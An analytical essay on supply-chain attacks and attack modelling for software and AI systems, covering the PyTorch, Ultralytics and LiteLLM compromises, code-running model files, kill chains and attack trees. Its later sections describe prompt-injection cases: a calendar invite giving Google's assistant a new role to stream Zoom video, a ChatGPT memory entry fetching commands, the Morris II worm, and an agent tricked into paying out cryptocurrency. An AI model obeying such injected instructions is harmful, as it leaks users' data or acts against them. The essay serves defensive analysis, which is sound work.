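PyTorch, a widely used framework for building machine-learning models, has an experimental version that its developers rebuild every night. In December 2022 this nightly version depended on a package called torchtriton, which the developers hosted on their own server. According to PyTorch (2022), someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository for Python packages. The standard installer gave PyPI precedence, so people who installed the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. It collected passwords, access keys and other files and sent them to an outside server.

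Ladisa and colleagues' first tree, published that April, eight months before the PyTorch attack, already had a node for abusing the way an installer chooses between sources. Their 2023 article mentions the attack as an example. The tree also listed a suitable safeguard, rules that tell the installer where each package may come from. The experts in their survey rated such rules as good value, though one remarked that "very few projects" use them.

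The kill chain fits this case less well. The victims fetched and installed the package themselves, and the installer worked as designed, so the attacker did not exploit a flaw in their software. PyTorch's team learned of the problem on 30 December, after delivery. It then renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. Registering the original name on PyPI in advance would have stopped the attack.

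The theft also required more than installation, because the malicious program ran only when other code imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. A tree built by Budde and colleagues' rule has no AND node for this condition, so it would count every machine with the bad dependency as compromised.

The attack on Ultralytics, an AI library with almost 60 million downloads, began in the build. Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024) notes that the attackers used a flaw that somebody had already reported. They tampered with a cache that the project's automated build reused, and the build then added cryptocurrency-mining code to version 8.3.41. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, reports that one user noticed that the published package differed from the source code, and another that the processor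 was running at full capacity. In kill-chain terms, the high processor use was a sign of the last stage, when the attackers' program was already running.

What happened next counts against the claim that one mitigation breaks the chain. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the malicious version disappeared from PyPI at 09:15 on 5 December, after about 12 hours. At 12:47 the same build produced another, which stayed up for an hour. On 7 December the attackers uploaded two more versions directly, using an old PyPI access token that nobody had revoked. The build and the token were alternatives under an OR node, so closing one left the other open.

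Tracing the attack backwards, as Hutchins and colleagues recommend, worked much better. PyPI keeps attestations, which are signed records of how each package was published. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that these records showed the two earlier malicious versions had come through the project's normal build, so investigators knew the attackers had changed either the source code or the build. The two later versions had no attestations, which pointed to the stolen token. Fixing the reported flaw would have prevented the earlier uploads, and revoking the token would have prevented the later ones.

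Ultralytics claimed that the attackers had bypassed PyPI's signing system. Gooding (2024), in *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*, calls this claim unfounded, and the attestations support that judgement. They correctly recorded that the project's own build had published the packages, but they could not reveal that someone had tampered with the build.

The LiteLLM attackers got in through a security tool. LiteLLM lets programs use language models from different companies through one interface. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the understanding of what happened held by the company behind LiteLLM. LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy, a program that looks for security flaws, without specifying a version, and so ran one that attackers had compromised. All steps of the build shared one environment, which also held long-lasting credentials for publishing releases,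 so the compromised scanner could read them.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers uploaded a malicious version directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, and another soon afterwards. Both searched users' machines for passwords and access keys. Akamai (2026) describes the attack as part of a cascade. The same group appears to have used stolen credentials against the security company Checkmarx the day before and against the Telnyx package three days later. This is the loop in Ladisa and colleagues' tree, where attackers use one compromised component to compromise the next. The LiteLLM attack was also both an infection through a malicious component and a misuse of a maintainer's credentials, so a scheme that assigns each incident to a single class would leave out one of them.

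An analyst would normally add a security scanner to an attack tree as a countermeasure that makes an attack less likely to succeed, but here the scanner gave the attackers access. The seemingly separate steps of scanning and publishing shared an environment, and this common cause let one failure lead straight to the other. After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI had advised that the difficulty for attackers "increases drastically for each added mitigation", but that is true only when the mitigations do not share a weakness.

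Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, because PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine. The malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times before the quarantine.

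Several controls could have stopped the attack. LiteLLM could have pinned Trivy to an exact version known to be safe, or kept the publishing credentials away from the scanner. Its users could have pinned LiteLLM. The company's official Docker image, a ready-made installation, did so and was unaffected. But PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations take the newest version.

PyPI now also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing any new release. That would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions and at least three of the four from Ultralytics, but not torchtriton, which was available for about five days. Waiting also delays urgent security patches. Users reported both the Ultralytics and LiteLLM attacks, so waiting may work less well if everyone does it, unless security researchers find the malicious packages first.

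In all three incidents, people discovered the attack only after victims had begun installing the package. Hutchins and colleagues wanted defenders to detect intrusions earlier, but a company that installs packages cannot watch an attacker tamper with someone else's build. The kill chain still describes the order of events, even though different organisations control its stages.

### Model files that run code

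Pickle, a Python format for saving data, is the best-known model file format that can run code on loading. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can include function calls that Python runs as it loads the file. HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Threats* (2023) demonstrates this with a hijacked model that steals training data from a badly configured cloud account. HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in publicizing the risk because it sells a service that scans models for such code, but the risk comes from how pickle works.

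An attack through a model file that runs code when loaded suits an attack tree, because the attacker's code either runs or does not. A defender can remove that leaf from the tree by refusing formats that can contain code and using one such as safetensors, which stores only a model's weights and a description of their layout. Scanning is less conclusive, and *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that a platform scanned the files of malicious models and failed to detect them.

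The usual controls answer different questions, and all of them can give a correct answer about a harmful file.

| Control | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A format without code, such as safetensors | Loading the weights will not run code hidden among them | Harmful behaviour in the weights, or code in accompanying scripts |
| A malware scanner | The file contains nothing that the scanner recognises as malicious | New or disguised code |
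| A hash or lock file | The file is identical to the one on record | Tampering before somebody recorded it |
| A signature | The holder of a certain key approved the file, and nobody has changed it since | A dishonest signer, or a thief with the key |
| A build attestation | A certain build process produced the file | Tampering with that process, as at Ultralytics |

The article in *Communications of the ACM* uses "malicious AI model" for files with embedded code, but also for models that learned from poisoned data, leak private information through their answers, or have a backdoor. The controls in the table can find or exclude embedded code. They also establish where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it, but not how the model behaves. A model that learned a backdoor from its training data can come from its genuine publisher, in a safe format, with a valid signature.

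After the attack, LiteLLM checked its earlier releases by computing their hashes, scanning them for known traces of the attack and comparing their contents with the source code. It could then give its users a list of clean versions. Security teams cannot yet show in this way that a suspect model's weights are clean.

### Parts that pass inspection separately

Besides packages and weights, people download text files with a model. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied two kinds: wrappers, which are scripts and templates that prepare the model's input and process its output, and metadata files, which hold settings. They designed a wrapper and a metadata file that changed the system's answers only in combination, without altering the model, its training data or the user's prompts. They tested the attack on fifteen language and vision-language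 models, some open and others available only through a company's interface.

Arif and colleagues also put the whole attack into one file. This worked too, but the attack was easy to find by inspecting the file. Splitting it between two files made it harder to detect, because neither contained the complete condition for changing the answer.

The experiment does not show that such attacks are easy to carry out. The effects were mild, such as extra text before an answer. The attack also needed someone to supply a secret value to the running system, which an attacker who only publishes files may be unable to do. The wrapper had to contain code for altering answers, and a careful reviewer might have questioned that code without seeing the metadata.

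An attack tree can easily represent the combination with an AND node above the two files. Schneier's simplest markings also work, because the change is ordinary code that works whenever its conditions hold. But neither Ladisa and colleagues' taxonomy nor Budde and colleagues' converted trees contain AND nodes. A tree made only of OR nodes implies that a defender who has cleared every component has cleared the whole system, which doesn't follow if two harmless-looking components can do harm together.

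Most of the controls in the table examine one file at a time, and checking combinations is much more work. A system with 100 components has 4,950 pairs, and an attack can use more than two components. Signing each file does not solve the problem, because a malicious developer can sign every file used in the attack. Arif and colleagues instead propose a program that verifies the wrapper and records how it behaves each time the model produces an answer. This moves part of the inspection from the separate files to the assembled system.

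## Do kill chains written for AI describe real attacks on deployed models?

The attacks on packages and model files relied mostly on malicious code, so methods developed for conventional software describe them fairly well. An attack on a deployed model may involve no code, only a prompt injection of a few sentences in an email or on a web page. Security organisations have written new catalogues and kill chains to cover these attacks.

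### MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI

ATLAS dates from 2020 and follows the design of ATT&CK. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to ATT&CK tactics, such as reconnaissance, persistence (keeping a foothold) and exfiltration (getting stolen data out). The other two exist only in ATLAS. "AI model access" covers ways of reaching a model, from querying a public service to having full knowledge of the model's internals. "AI attack staging" covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model or crafting the data for an attack.

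The release numbers the tactics from 1 to 16, but an attack need not follow that order. Staging is number 13, after initial access, lateral movement (spreading to other parts of the system) and the collection of data, even though attackers can do some of it offline. Some techniques also belong to several tactics. Jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something it was trained to refuse, counts as both evading defences and gaining privileges.

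The ATLAS catalogue has grown quickly. In September 2025, MITRE counted 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. Its May 2026 data contain 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026), and EC-Council, which trains security staff, gives a later total of 57 case studies and 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques. ATT&CK has about four times as many entries for company networks alone. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that sixteen companies contributed to the latest phase of work, which expanded coverage of language models and agents, and that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly.

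ATLAS relies on documented attacks, but some of them happened only in a laboratory. Since September 2025, MITRE has rated the evidence for each technique. The lowest rating, "feasible", means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The higher ratings are "demonstrated" and "realized". In the July 2026 release, MITRE rates acquiring public AI artefacts as "realized", the narrower technique of acquiring public datasets as "demonstrated", and studying a target's technical blogs as "feasible".

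The ATLAS case studies also vary. One, contributed by the security company Trend Micro, describes how a supply-chain compromise *could* poison a model's development, based on what the company calls a real-world scenario. The number of case studies therefore does not measure how often attackers succeed, and ATLAS cannot include attacks that nobody noticed or reported.

ATLAS treats the machine-learning supply chain mainly as a means of initial access. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* defines a single technique for gaining that access through hardware, data, software or the model itself, and notes that the attacker may need further access to complete the attack. MITRE's *Data* also includes outside firms that label data, because an attacker can alter the labels without changing the examples. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* covers both new models and tampered copies of existing ones. ATLAS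 lists poisoning training data under persistence, however, so an analyst tracing a poisoned dataset from publication to a deployed model has to combine entries from different parts of the catalogue.

Cisco published a rival framework in December 2025. Its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that ATLAS and other existing frameworks each cover "only slices" of the problem. It says ATLAS partially covers the supply chain and a model's life cycle, but does not cover harmful content, attacks through images or sound, or systems with several agents or tools. In Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025), Amy Chang, who leads AI security research at Cisco, calls the existing frameworks "insufficient".

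Cisco has an interest in this comparison. It gave its own framework full marks in every category and is adapting one of its products to fit it. At least one of its criticisms was out of date. MITRE had added techniques for attacks on agents three months before Cisco's report, yet a presentation by Cisco (2026) still showed no coverage of them. Harmful content is arguably outside the scope of a catalogue of attacks, since a model can give dangerous advice without an attacker. The partial mark for the supply chain seems fair, because ATLAS has one technique with a few variants, while even the first version of Ladisa and colleagues' tree had 107 attack vectors for open-source code alone.

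The boundary between the two MITRE catalogues is also becoming less clear. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK added techniques that MITRE describes as AI-focused. These include prompt injection, according to the Japanese trade report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026).

### NVIDIA's AI kill chain

A kill chain for AI puts the steps of an attack in order, which ATLAS does not. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* describes five stages. The attacker studies the application (recon), places malicious input where the model will read it (poison), takes control of the model's output (hijack), makes that control last (persist) and causes harm through whatever the output is connected to (impact). The framework adds a loop between the stages for agents, which an attacker may be able to steer repeatedly. NVIDIA lists defences for every stage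 and advises developers to assume that prompt injection will happen.

Its worked example is an imagined attack on an application that uses a database of documents to answer questions. The attacker hides instructions in a public forum post, which the application copies into the database. When a user asks about the post's topic, the model reads the post, follows the instructions and puts private data into its answer in a form that the user's browser sends to the attacker.

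NVIDIA notes that persistence is "automatic" in this case because the post stays in the database. The post is already there before the hijack, although the kill chain places the hijack before persistence. NVIDIA also recommends processing untrusted posts separately from private documents, and relies on this separation at the hijack, persist and impact stages. A flaw in the separation would therefore weaken all three stages, even though their defences appear independent.

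### The promptware kill chain

Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, propose a more detailed model and compare it with published attacks. Schneier also introduced attack trees. The three researchers object that people use "prompt injection" for almost any security failure in a language model, which hides what happens after the model has read the attacker's text. They use "promptware" for input that exploits a language model to misuse the permissions of the application around it. Most of the seven stages in their kill chain give a conventional name to something AI researchers had already named.

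| Stage | What it means in an AI application | When an attacker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Prompt injection | Always |
| Privilege escalation | Jailbreaking | When the model would otherwise refuse |
| Reconnaissance | Making the model report which files, tools and data it can reach | When the attacker does not know the application in advance |
| Persistence | Leaving instructions in stored documents or in the model's long-term memory | For command and control, or to avoid repeating the injection |
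| Command and control | Making the application fetch new instructions from the internet | To change the attack while it is under way |
| Lateral movement | Spreading to other agents, applications or users | To reach beyond the first target |
| Actions on objective | Data theft, fraud, running code or operating physical devices | Always, since this is the attacker's goal |

An earlier version of the paper had a five-stage kill chain with no reconnaissance stage. It treated command and control as the most advanced form of persistence.

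The Lockheed Martin and NVIDIA chains both begin with reconnaissance, in which attackers research a target before they attack it. The promptware chain unusually puts reconnaissance after entry, because the injected text instructs the model to examine its surroundings. This could help an attacker who plants text on a web page without knowing which application will read it. NVIDIA's defences against reconnaissance, such as less informative error messages and monitoring for suspicious queries, mostly address reconnaissance done before entry.

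In Nassi and colleagues' kill chain, attackers can also skip stages, merge them or carry them out together. This avoids Pols's objection to the original kill chain, that real intruders do not complete every stage. But the original was useful to defenders because it implied that they could stop an attack by blocking any one stage, which may not work if most stages are optional.

### What the 36 incidents show

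Nassi and colleagues applied the chain to 36 incidents and studies published between February 2023 and January 2026, and counted the stages in each.

| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 (58%) |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 (71%) |
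| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 (61%) |

No attack had more than five stages. The paper's abstract reports 21 attacks with four or more stages, but the table adds up to 22. The text also reports two five-stage attacks in 2024, while the table lists three. These small discrepancies suggest that it is not always obvious which stages an attack contains.

All 36 attacks include initial access and an action on the objective, and 33 include jailbreaking. The four-stage attacks have these three stages plus persistence (nine cases) or lateral movement (four cases). Reconnaissance appears only once.

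Only two attacks achieved command and control through the model itself. In October 2024, a researcher planted an entry in ChatGPT's memory that made the chatbot repeatedly fetch new commands from a public web page. An attack on Microsoft Copilot in January 2026 did something similar within a single session. The two stages that distinguish the seven-stage version from the earlier one therefore appear in three of the 36 attacks.

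Some other attackers used prompt injection to run code on a computer and then installed an ordinary remote-control program. Nassi and colleagues recognise that running code this way can start a separate, conventional kill chain, with the language model as only the point of entry.

Much of the increase in length depends on what counts as persistence. In nine of the 17 attacks with this stage, the instructions stayed in an email, document or other stored item that the application might retrieve again, which NVIDIA called automatic persistence. If those nine cases did not count as persistence, the share of attacks with four or more stages would start lower but still rise, from 5 of 12 in 2024 (42%) to 12 of the 21 later ones (57%).

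The selection of attacks is a bigger problem. Nassi and colleagues did not take a random sample, and most of their cases are demonstrations by researchers and security companies. Of the 36 cases, 12 came from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, and another three came from Nassi and collaborators. All three of the Nassi cases have five stages, and one of them is the only case of the 36 that includes reconnaissance.

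Choosing prominent cases probably exaggerates the trend. In 2023, it was news that a chatbot could follow instructions on a web page. By 2025, a researcher needed a more elaborate attack to attract attention, so simple attacks may have become less likely to be included in the survey even if they remained common. The numbers are also small. The 2023 figure is based on three attacks, and if two of the short attacks in 2024 had been long, that year's share would have been 75%, above the share for the later period.

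The survey is better evidence of what attackers can now do than of how often criminals do it. Applications have gained long-term memory, access to email and tools that act on other systems, and one successful demonstration is enough to show that an attacker can exploit such a feature. The number of stages in an attack also does not measure its harm. In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency in an attack with only three stages. It was the 482nd attempt, so a low success rate per attempt gave little protection.

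All 36 attacks in the survey reached their objective, so it cannot test the central claim of a kill chain, that a defender can stop an attack by breaking it at one stage. The Lockheed Martin examples had the opposite bias, because the defenders had stopped every attack.

### One document, several stages

One attack that Nassi and colleagues examine in detail began with a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions for Google's assistant. The assistant read them when the user asked about upcoming appointments. The instructions gave it a new role and told it to wait until the user said something like "thanks". The assistant then opened the Zoom app, which streamed video of the user.

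The analysis divides this attack into five stages: initial access (the invitation), privilege escalation (the new role), persistence (the entry's place in the calendar), lateral movement (opening another app) and the objective (the video). But the attacker only sent the invitation, and its text contained the instructions for everything that followed. A filter that missed this text at the first stage might miss it again when the assistant retrieved it from the calendar. In the 2009 attack on Lockheed Martin, by contrast, different stages involved an email, a software flaw, a program written to disk and an outside server, and each left evidence that a different defence could detect.

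*The AI Kill Chain*, by security testers at Pillar Security, reports that the usual sequence "collapses" into four steps because command and control and lateral movement happen as an agent makes one tool call after another. The attacker does not have to return between steps, and a defender may have only seconds to respond.

Other promptware has separate steps. Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in 2024, made email assistants copy its instructions into the messages they wrote. To spread, it needed each new recipient's assistant to retrieve and obey those instructions, and each new message gave defenders another chance to detect it. The ChatGPT attack with command and control also depended on a lasting memory entry, which the user could delete, and on repeated visits to an outside page. For attacks like these, the promptware chain identifies separate points where defenders can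 intervene.

### Defending after entry

The practical argument for the promptware chain is that it draws attention to what can happen after the initial prompt. An attacker can do much less with an application that has no long-term memory, cannot contact other systems and has no powerful tools, even if it is as easy to manipulate as one with all three. Nassi and colleagues recommend assuming that attackers will gain initial access and limiting what they can do next.

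The review also uses the kill chain to look for gaps in existing research. Of the 21 classes of defence it covers, none addresses reconnaissance, three address command and control, three address lateral movement, and seven address actions on the objective. Sorting the defences by stage makes these gaps easier to see, although the lack of defences against reconnaissance matters less if attackers rarely need it.

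Supporters of such frameworks also value a shared vocabulary. According to Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), teams without one often overlook risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. But the frameworks themselves do not yet share one. Prompt injection belongs to execution in ATLAS and to initial access in the promptware chain. NVIDIA divides it between poisoning, when the attacker places the text, and hijacking, when the model follows it. Three teams could describe the same attack accurately but record it at different stages. A draft taxonomy from NIST (2026) classifies attacks by several characteristics, including the attacker's goals and knowledge, rather than relying on a single sequence.

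The case for defending later stages is strongest if developers cannot secure the first stage. Britain's NCSC argues that they cannot secure it completely, and Nassi and colleagues quote its warning that treating prompt injection like SQL injection is a "serious mistake".

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database command separately, with a marked place for the user's text. The database then treats whatever the user types as data. The fix does not depend on recognising malicious wording, so it works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

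A language model has no marked place for data. A developer can add labels that identify a document as data, but the labels are tokens too, and the model has learned to follow them only most of the time. Filters for known attacks can also fail, because an attacker can try new wording.

This supports the promptware chain's emphasis on what happens after entry, but it also makes several of the later stages less useful for stopping an attack. Jailbreaks and instructions to save something to memory or forward it to another user all succeed or fail depending on how the same model responds to the same text. A defence at one of these stages that relies on the model to recognise a malicious instruction may therefore fail for the same reason as the defence at the first stage.

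Most of the available defences make a successful attack less likely but do not rule it out. Nassi and colleagues put 15 of their 21 classes of defence in this category, and three in a category for limiting the damage afterwards. Only two are purely preventive, and another can be preventive if its rules are strict enough. Some defences are also used at more than one stage of an attack. For example, programs that screen text for injected instructions can help against initial access, persistence and command and control, so a message that evades the screening may get through at all three stages. Requiring several models to agree before an action goes ahead has a similar weakness, because the models can make the same mistake.

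The two preventive classes significantly restrict what the application can do for its users. One isolates any operation that the model triggers, so that it cannot affect the rest of the system. The other separates instructions from data, for example by using one model for the user's request and another for untrusted documents. This does not contradict the NCSC, because the second model may still follow a malicious instruction. The separation protects the system because that model has no power to act on the instruction.

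Simon Willison, a programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", has identified three conditions for data theft from such an application. It must read untrusted content, have access to private data and be able to communicate with the outside world. All three may be true before an attacker arrives, so they are not stages of a kill chain. In an attack tree, they would sit below an AND node. Removing any one would prevent the theft, however persuasive the injected text was, but an email assistant normally needs all three to be useful.

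## What happens when an attack tree contains a learned model?

Willison's three conditions for data theft suit an AND node because a developer can check each one by reading the application's design. The leaf for the injection itself, "the model follows the hidden instructions", is harder to assign a value because the value varies with the model, the wording and the number of attempts. Since 2021, researchers who draw attack trees for machine-learning systems have left such leaves blank, measured them, used values from known software flaws or relied on expert judgement.

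### Choosing defences without numbers

In an early example, Xiong, Buffett and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council used attack trees to choose defences along the whole pipeline (*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, 2021). They first identified what needs protecting, such as the raw data and the trained model, and mapped the points where an adversary could reach each of these. They then drew trees of published attacks that threatened each objective. Finally, they used the trees to place published defences at the stages from data collection to retraining.

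The trees have no costs or probabilities. A developer could use them to notice that a stage has no defence, but not to judge how good an existing defence is. This is a serious gap because defences can be weaker than claimed. The same survey, by Xiong and colleagues, describes how Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that had claimed to make models robust. Under a more varied set of attacks, most were less robust than the papers had claimed, and several defences failed altogether.

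The survey also describes a proposal to test a model against increasingly strong attacks and plot its accuracy as a curve. A leaf holds only one number, so an analyst would have to pick one point on the curve, which means assuming a particular strength of attack.

### Measured error rates on the leaves

*Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi and Aoki, 2023) puts numbers on the leaves of its attack trees. The trees cover evasion attacks, in which someone gives a finished model a misleading input. In one experiment the paper cites, three small circles on a road made a Tesla's autopilot change into the opposing lane. The trees leave out poisoned data, tampered model files and everything else that happens before deployment, so they test the method's arithmetic on a learned model but do not assess the supply chain.

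Yamaguchi and Aoki separate two kinds of leaf. A conventional leaf, such as placing stickers on a stop sign, has a probability that analysts could in principle take from records such as crime statistics. A learned leaf stands for a method of generating misleading images, and its value starts from the share of images on which the method makes the classifier err. The attack probability (AP) then works its way up the tree by three rules:

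Method: AP = err × freq

Scenario: AP = max(AP of its methods) × Π(prob of its conventional steps)

Each node above: AP = Σ wᵢ × AP(childᵢ)

Here *err* is the measured error rate and *freq* is a number between 0 and 1 for how readily attackers would use the method. A scenario is one complete way of carrying out the attack and needs at least one working method and all of its conventional steps, so the attacker picks the best method and the probabilities of the other steps multiply. Above the scenarios, the nodes group attacks by type, such as physical or digital, and each type has a weight *w* for how common it is.

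The researchers took four methods and worked out seven scenarios for a road-sign classifier. The resulting tree has 68 nodes, including nine leaves for methods and 23 for conventional steps. The attack probability at its root is 5.39 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 18,500.

Only one of the inputs to that figure came from an experiment.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each method | Varies | Measured on 50 test images |
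| How readily attackers would use a method | 0.9 if it is in a public library of attacks, 0.7 if not | Judgement |
| Probability of each conventional step | 0.01 to 0.1 | Judgement |
| Weight for what the attacker knows | 0.1 for full knowledge of the model, 0.3 for training a stand-in model, 0.6 for querying the real one (or 0.1 and 0.9 where querying does not apply) | Judgement |

The precision of 5.39 × 10⁻⁵ is misleading because its inputs are uncertain. With a sample of only fifty images, a method that fools the classifier on 31 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to 74%, and one that fools it on none could still have a true rate of almost 6%. The values assigned to the conventional steps add far more uncertainty. In a scenario with two such steps, their combined factor could be as low as 0.01 × 0.01 or as high as 0.1 × 0.1, a hundredfold difference that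 depends only on judgement.

It is also unclear which event the root value is the probability of. The calculation multiplies the error rate when somebody tries an attack by a weight for how often attackers choose it, so the result is closer to an index than to the chance that a particular car will misread a sign. An index can still be useful for comparing versions of one system, which is mainly how Yamaguchi and Aoki use it.

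They also calculate how many queries an attacker needs, where a query is an input sent to the model to learn from its answer. The calculation uses the same rules as Schneier's for cost and gives 215 queries for the road-sign system. An operator can act on this figure more easily than on the attack probability, by counting queries and cutting off an account.

### One defence, several leaves

In the most informative experiment, Yamaguchi and Aoki used a different classifier, which sorts pictures of clothing, and recalculated the root value after adding each of four defences. The first, adversarial training, trains the classifier on misleading images so that it learns to resist them. The second halves the data available for training a stand-in model, and the third makes the real model harder to access. The fourth blocks any account that sends more queries than the calculated minimum.

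| Defence | Attack probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1.05 × 10⁻³ |
| Adversarial training | 1.58 × 10⁻³ |
| Less data for a stand-in model | 1.04 × 10⁻³ |
| Harder query access | 5.38 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Query limit | 2.79 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Adversarial training and harder query access | 7.95 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Adversarial training and query limit | 1.31 × 10⁻⁵ |

Adversarial training, the only one of the four that changes the classifier, made the total about 50% worse. It reduced the error rates of most attacks that use a stand-in model to zero and prevented the attacks that need full knowledge of the classifier. But it made one query method more successful, and that method belonged to the easiest scenario.

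The query limit eliminated all the query attacks and reduced the total to 2.79 × 10⁻⁵, so those attacks had supplied about 97% of the original total. Adversarial training raised their contribution from about 1.02 × 10⁻³ to 1.57 × 10⁻³ but halved that of all other attacks. Combining the two defenses gave the lowest total of all, because the query limit removed the attacks whose contribution adversarial training had increased and left only those whose contribution it had reduced.

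An analyst who tested the two defences separately would have missed this. Adversarial training alone multiplied the total by 1.5 and the query limit alone multiplied it by 0.027, so treating their effects as independent gives a combined total of 4.2 × 10⁻⁵. The total calculated with both defences in place is less than a third of that. The analyst would also have concluded from the separate results that adversarial training should be left out.

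In a conventional attack tree, a countermeasure usually addresses a particular leaf. In Schneier's tree for a safe, for example, a higher salary addresses the bribery leaf. Retraining a model can change every leaf that depends on it, making some attacks harder and others easier, so the analyst must measure all of those leaves again after each change. Yamaguchi and Aoki did this, which is the best feature of their study.

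Some of the other results follow directly from the assumptions. The researchers represented harder query access by halving the probability of that step, so the total fell by about half. Nobody tested whether a real access control would have that effect. For the query limit, they set the blocked methods to zero, which assumes that the limit works.

A subtler problem is that the weights are fixed, so attackers in this tree never switch methods in response to a defence. Schneier's attacker did switch, hiring thugs when the bribe went up. Here, the weight for query attacks stays at 0.6 even after a query limit has made them useless, as though most attackers would keep trying them. In a tree with a single split into 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, moving the blocked attackers to the other two branches in proportion would make the remaining risk 2.5 times as high. That would still be far below the risk with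 no defence, so the query limit would probably remain the best single defence.

### Scoring a healthcare assistant like software

Measuring error rates requires a finished model. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) gets figures at the design stage from the scores that security teams already give to software flaws. Its example is an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. The assistant consists of a web application, a store of health records, outside services such as translators, a language model, and an orchestrator that passes tasks between them.

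There is one tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and making the records unavailable. Every path has preconditions followed by execution, joined by a SAND gate. The preconditions are the ways an attacker could gain a foothold, and the execution is what the attacker does with it.

The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. Nagaraja and Bahsi match each leaf to a similar flaw in the public CVE catalogue and copy its exploitability, which is:

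E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors represent how close the attacker must be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges the attacker needs beforehand (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI). Conditions that make the attack easier have larger values. An OR node takes the highest exploitability among its children, and AND and SAND nodes take the lowest.

Prompt injection is one of five branches under the goal of interfering with medical procedures. Its precondition is control of the channel that carries prompts to the model, which the attacker can get in any of five ways:

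| Entry route | Exploitability | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking a user's account | 2.84 | Low |
| Hijacking a user's machine | 3.89 | Low |
| Being a malicious authorised user | 2.84 | Low |
| Stealing an access key | 2.07 | Low |
| Intercepting the web session | 2.22 | High |

The highest is 3.89. For the execution, direct and indirect injection both get the easiest setting for every factor:

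8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The path takes the lower of the two values, so it also scores 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi add the impact only at the root, to avoid counting it at every step. For this goal they assume a high impact on integrity alone, which scores 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The sum rounds up to a base score of 7.5, which CVSS classes as "high".

The model-tampering branch covers poisoning a model's training data, replacing the model, and extracting its contents. Its preconditions are access to the model's files and a lack of integrity checks on them. It also scores 3.89, with a base score of 7.5. Across the three trees, 13 of the 15 main branches have that base score.

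A companion study of the same assistant, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), makes it possible to check these scores. In it, Nagaraja and Bahsi rated the likelihood of each attack from 1 to 5, according to the knowledge and technical skill it would take.

| Branch | Exploitability | Base score | Likelihood in the companion study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 3.89 | 7.5 | 4 |
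| Mismanaged model sessions | 3.89 | 7.5 | 3–4 |
| Orchestration errors | 3.89 | 7.5 | 2–3 |
| Model tampering | 3.89 | 7.5 | 2–3 |
| Intercepting the web session | 2.22 | 5.9 | 3 |

The companion study rates prompt injection as clearly more likely than model tampering, because anyone who can type a prompt can attempt it, while tampering requires access to the weights or the training pipeline. The two attacks have equal CVSS scores. Intercepting the web session is rated at least as likely as model tampering in the companion study, but much less exploitable under CVSS. The same two people, analysing the same system in the same year, would therefore give its owner different priorities depending on which scale they used.

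Part of the reason is that the two scales measure different things. A CVSS score describes how easy a flaw is to exploit *if the system has it*. Nagaraja and Bahsi match "access to model artefacts" to a known flaw that anyone could exploit over a network, so the resulting score reflects how easy that flaw is to exploit, but not how likely the hospital's system is to contain anything like it.

### Is a learned weakness like a software flaw?

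Some leaves of the tree can reasonably be assessed by analogy with other products. Replacing a model file takes only an ordinary break-in and a file change, so a flaw that allowed it in one product is a fair guide to a similar flaw in another. The same is true of stolen keys and intercepted sessions.

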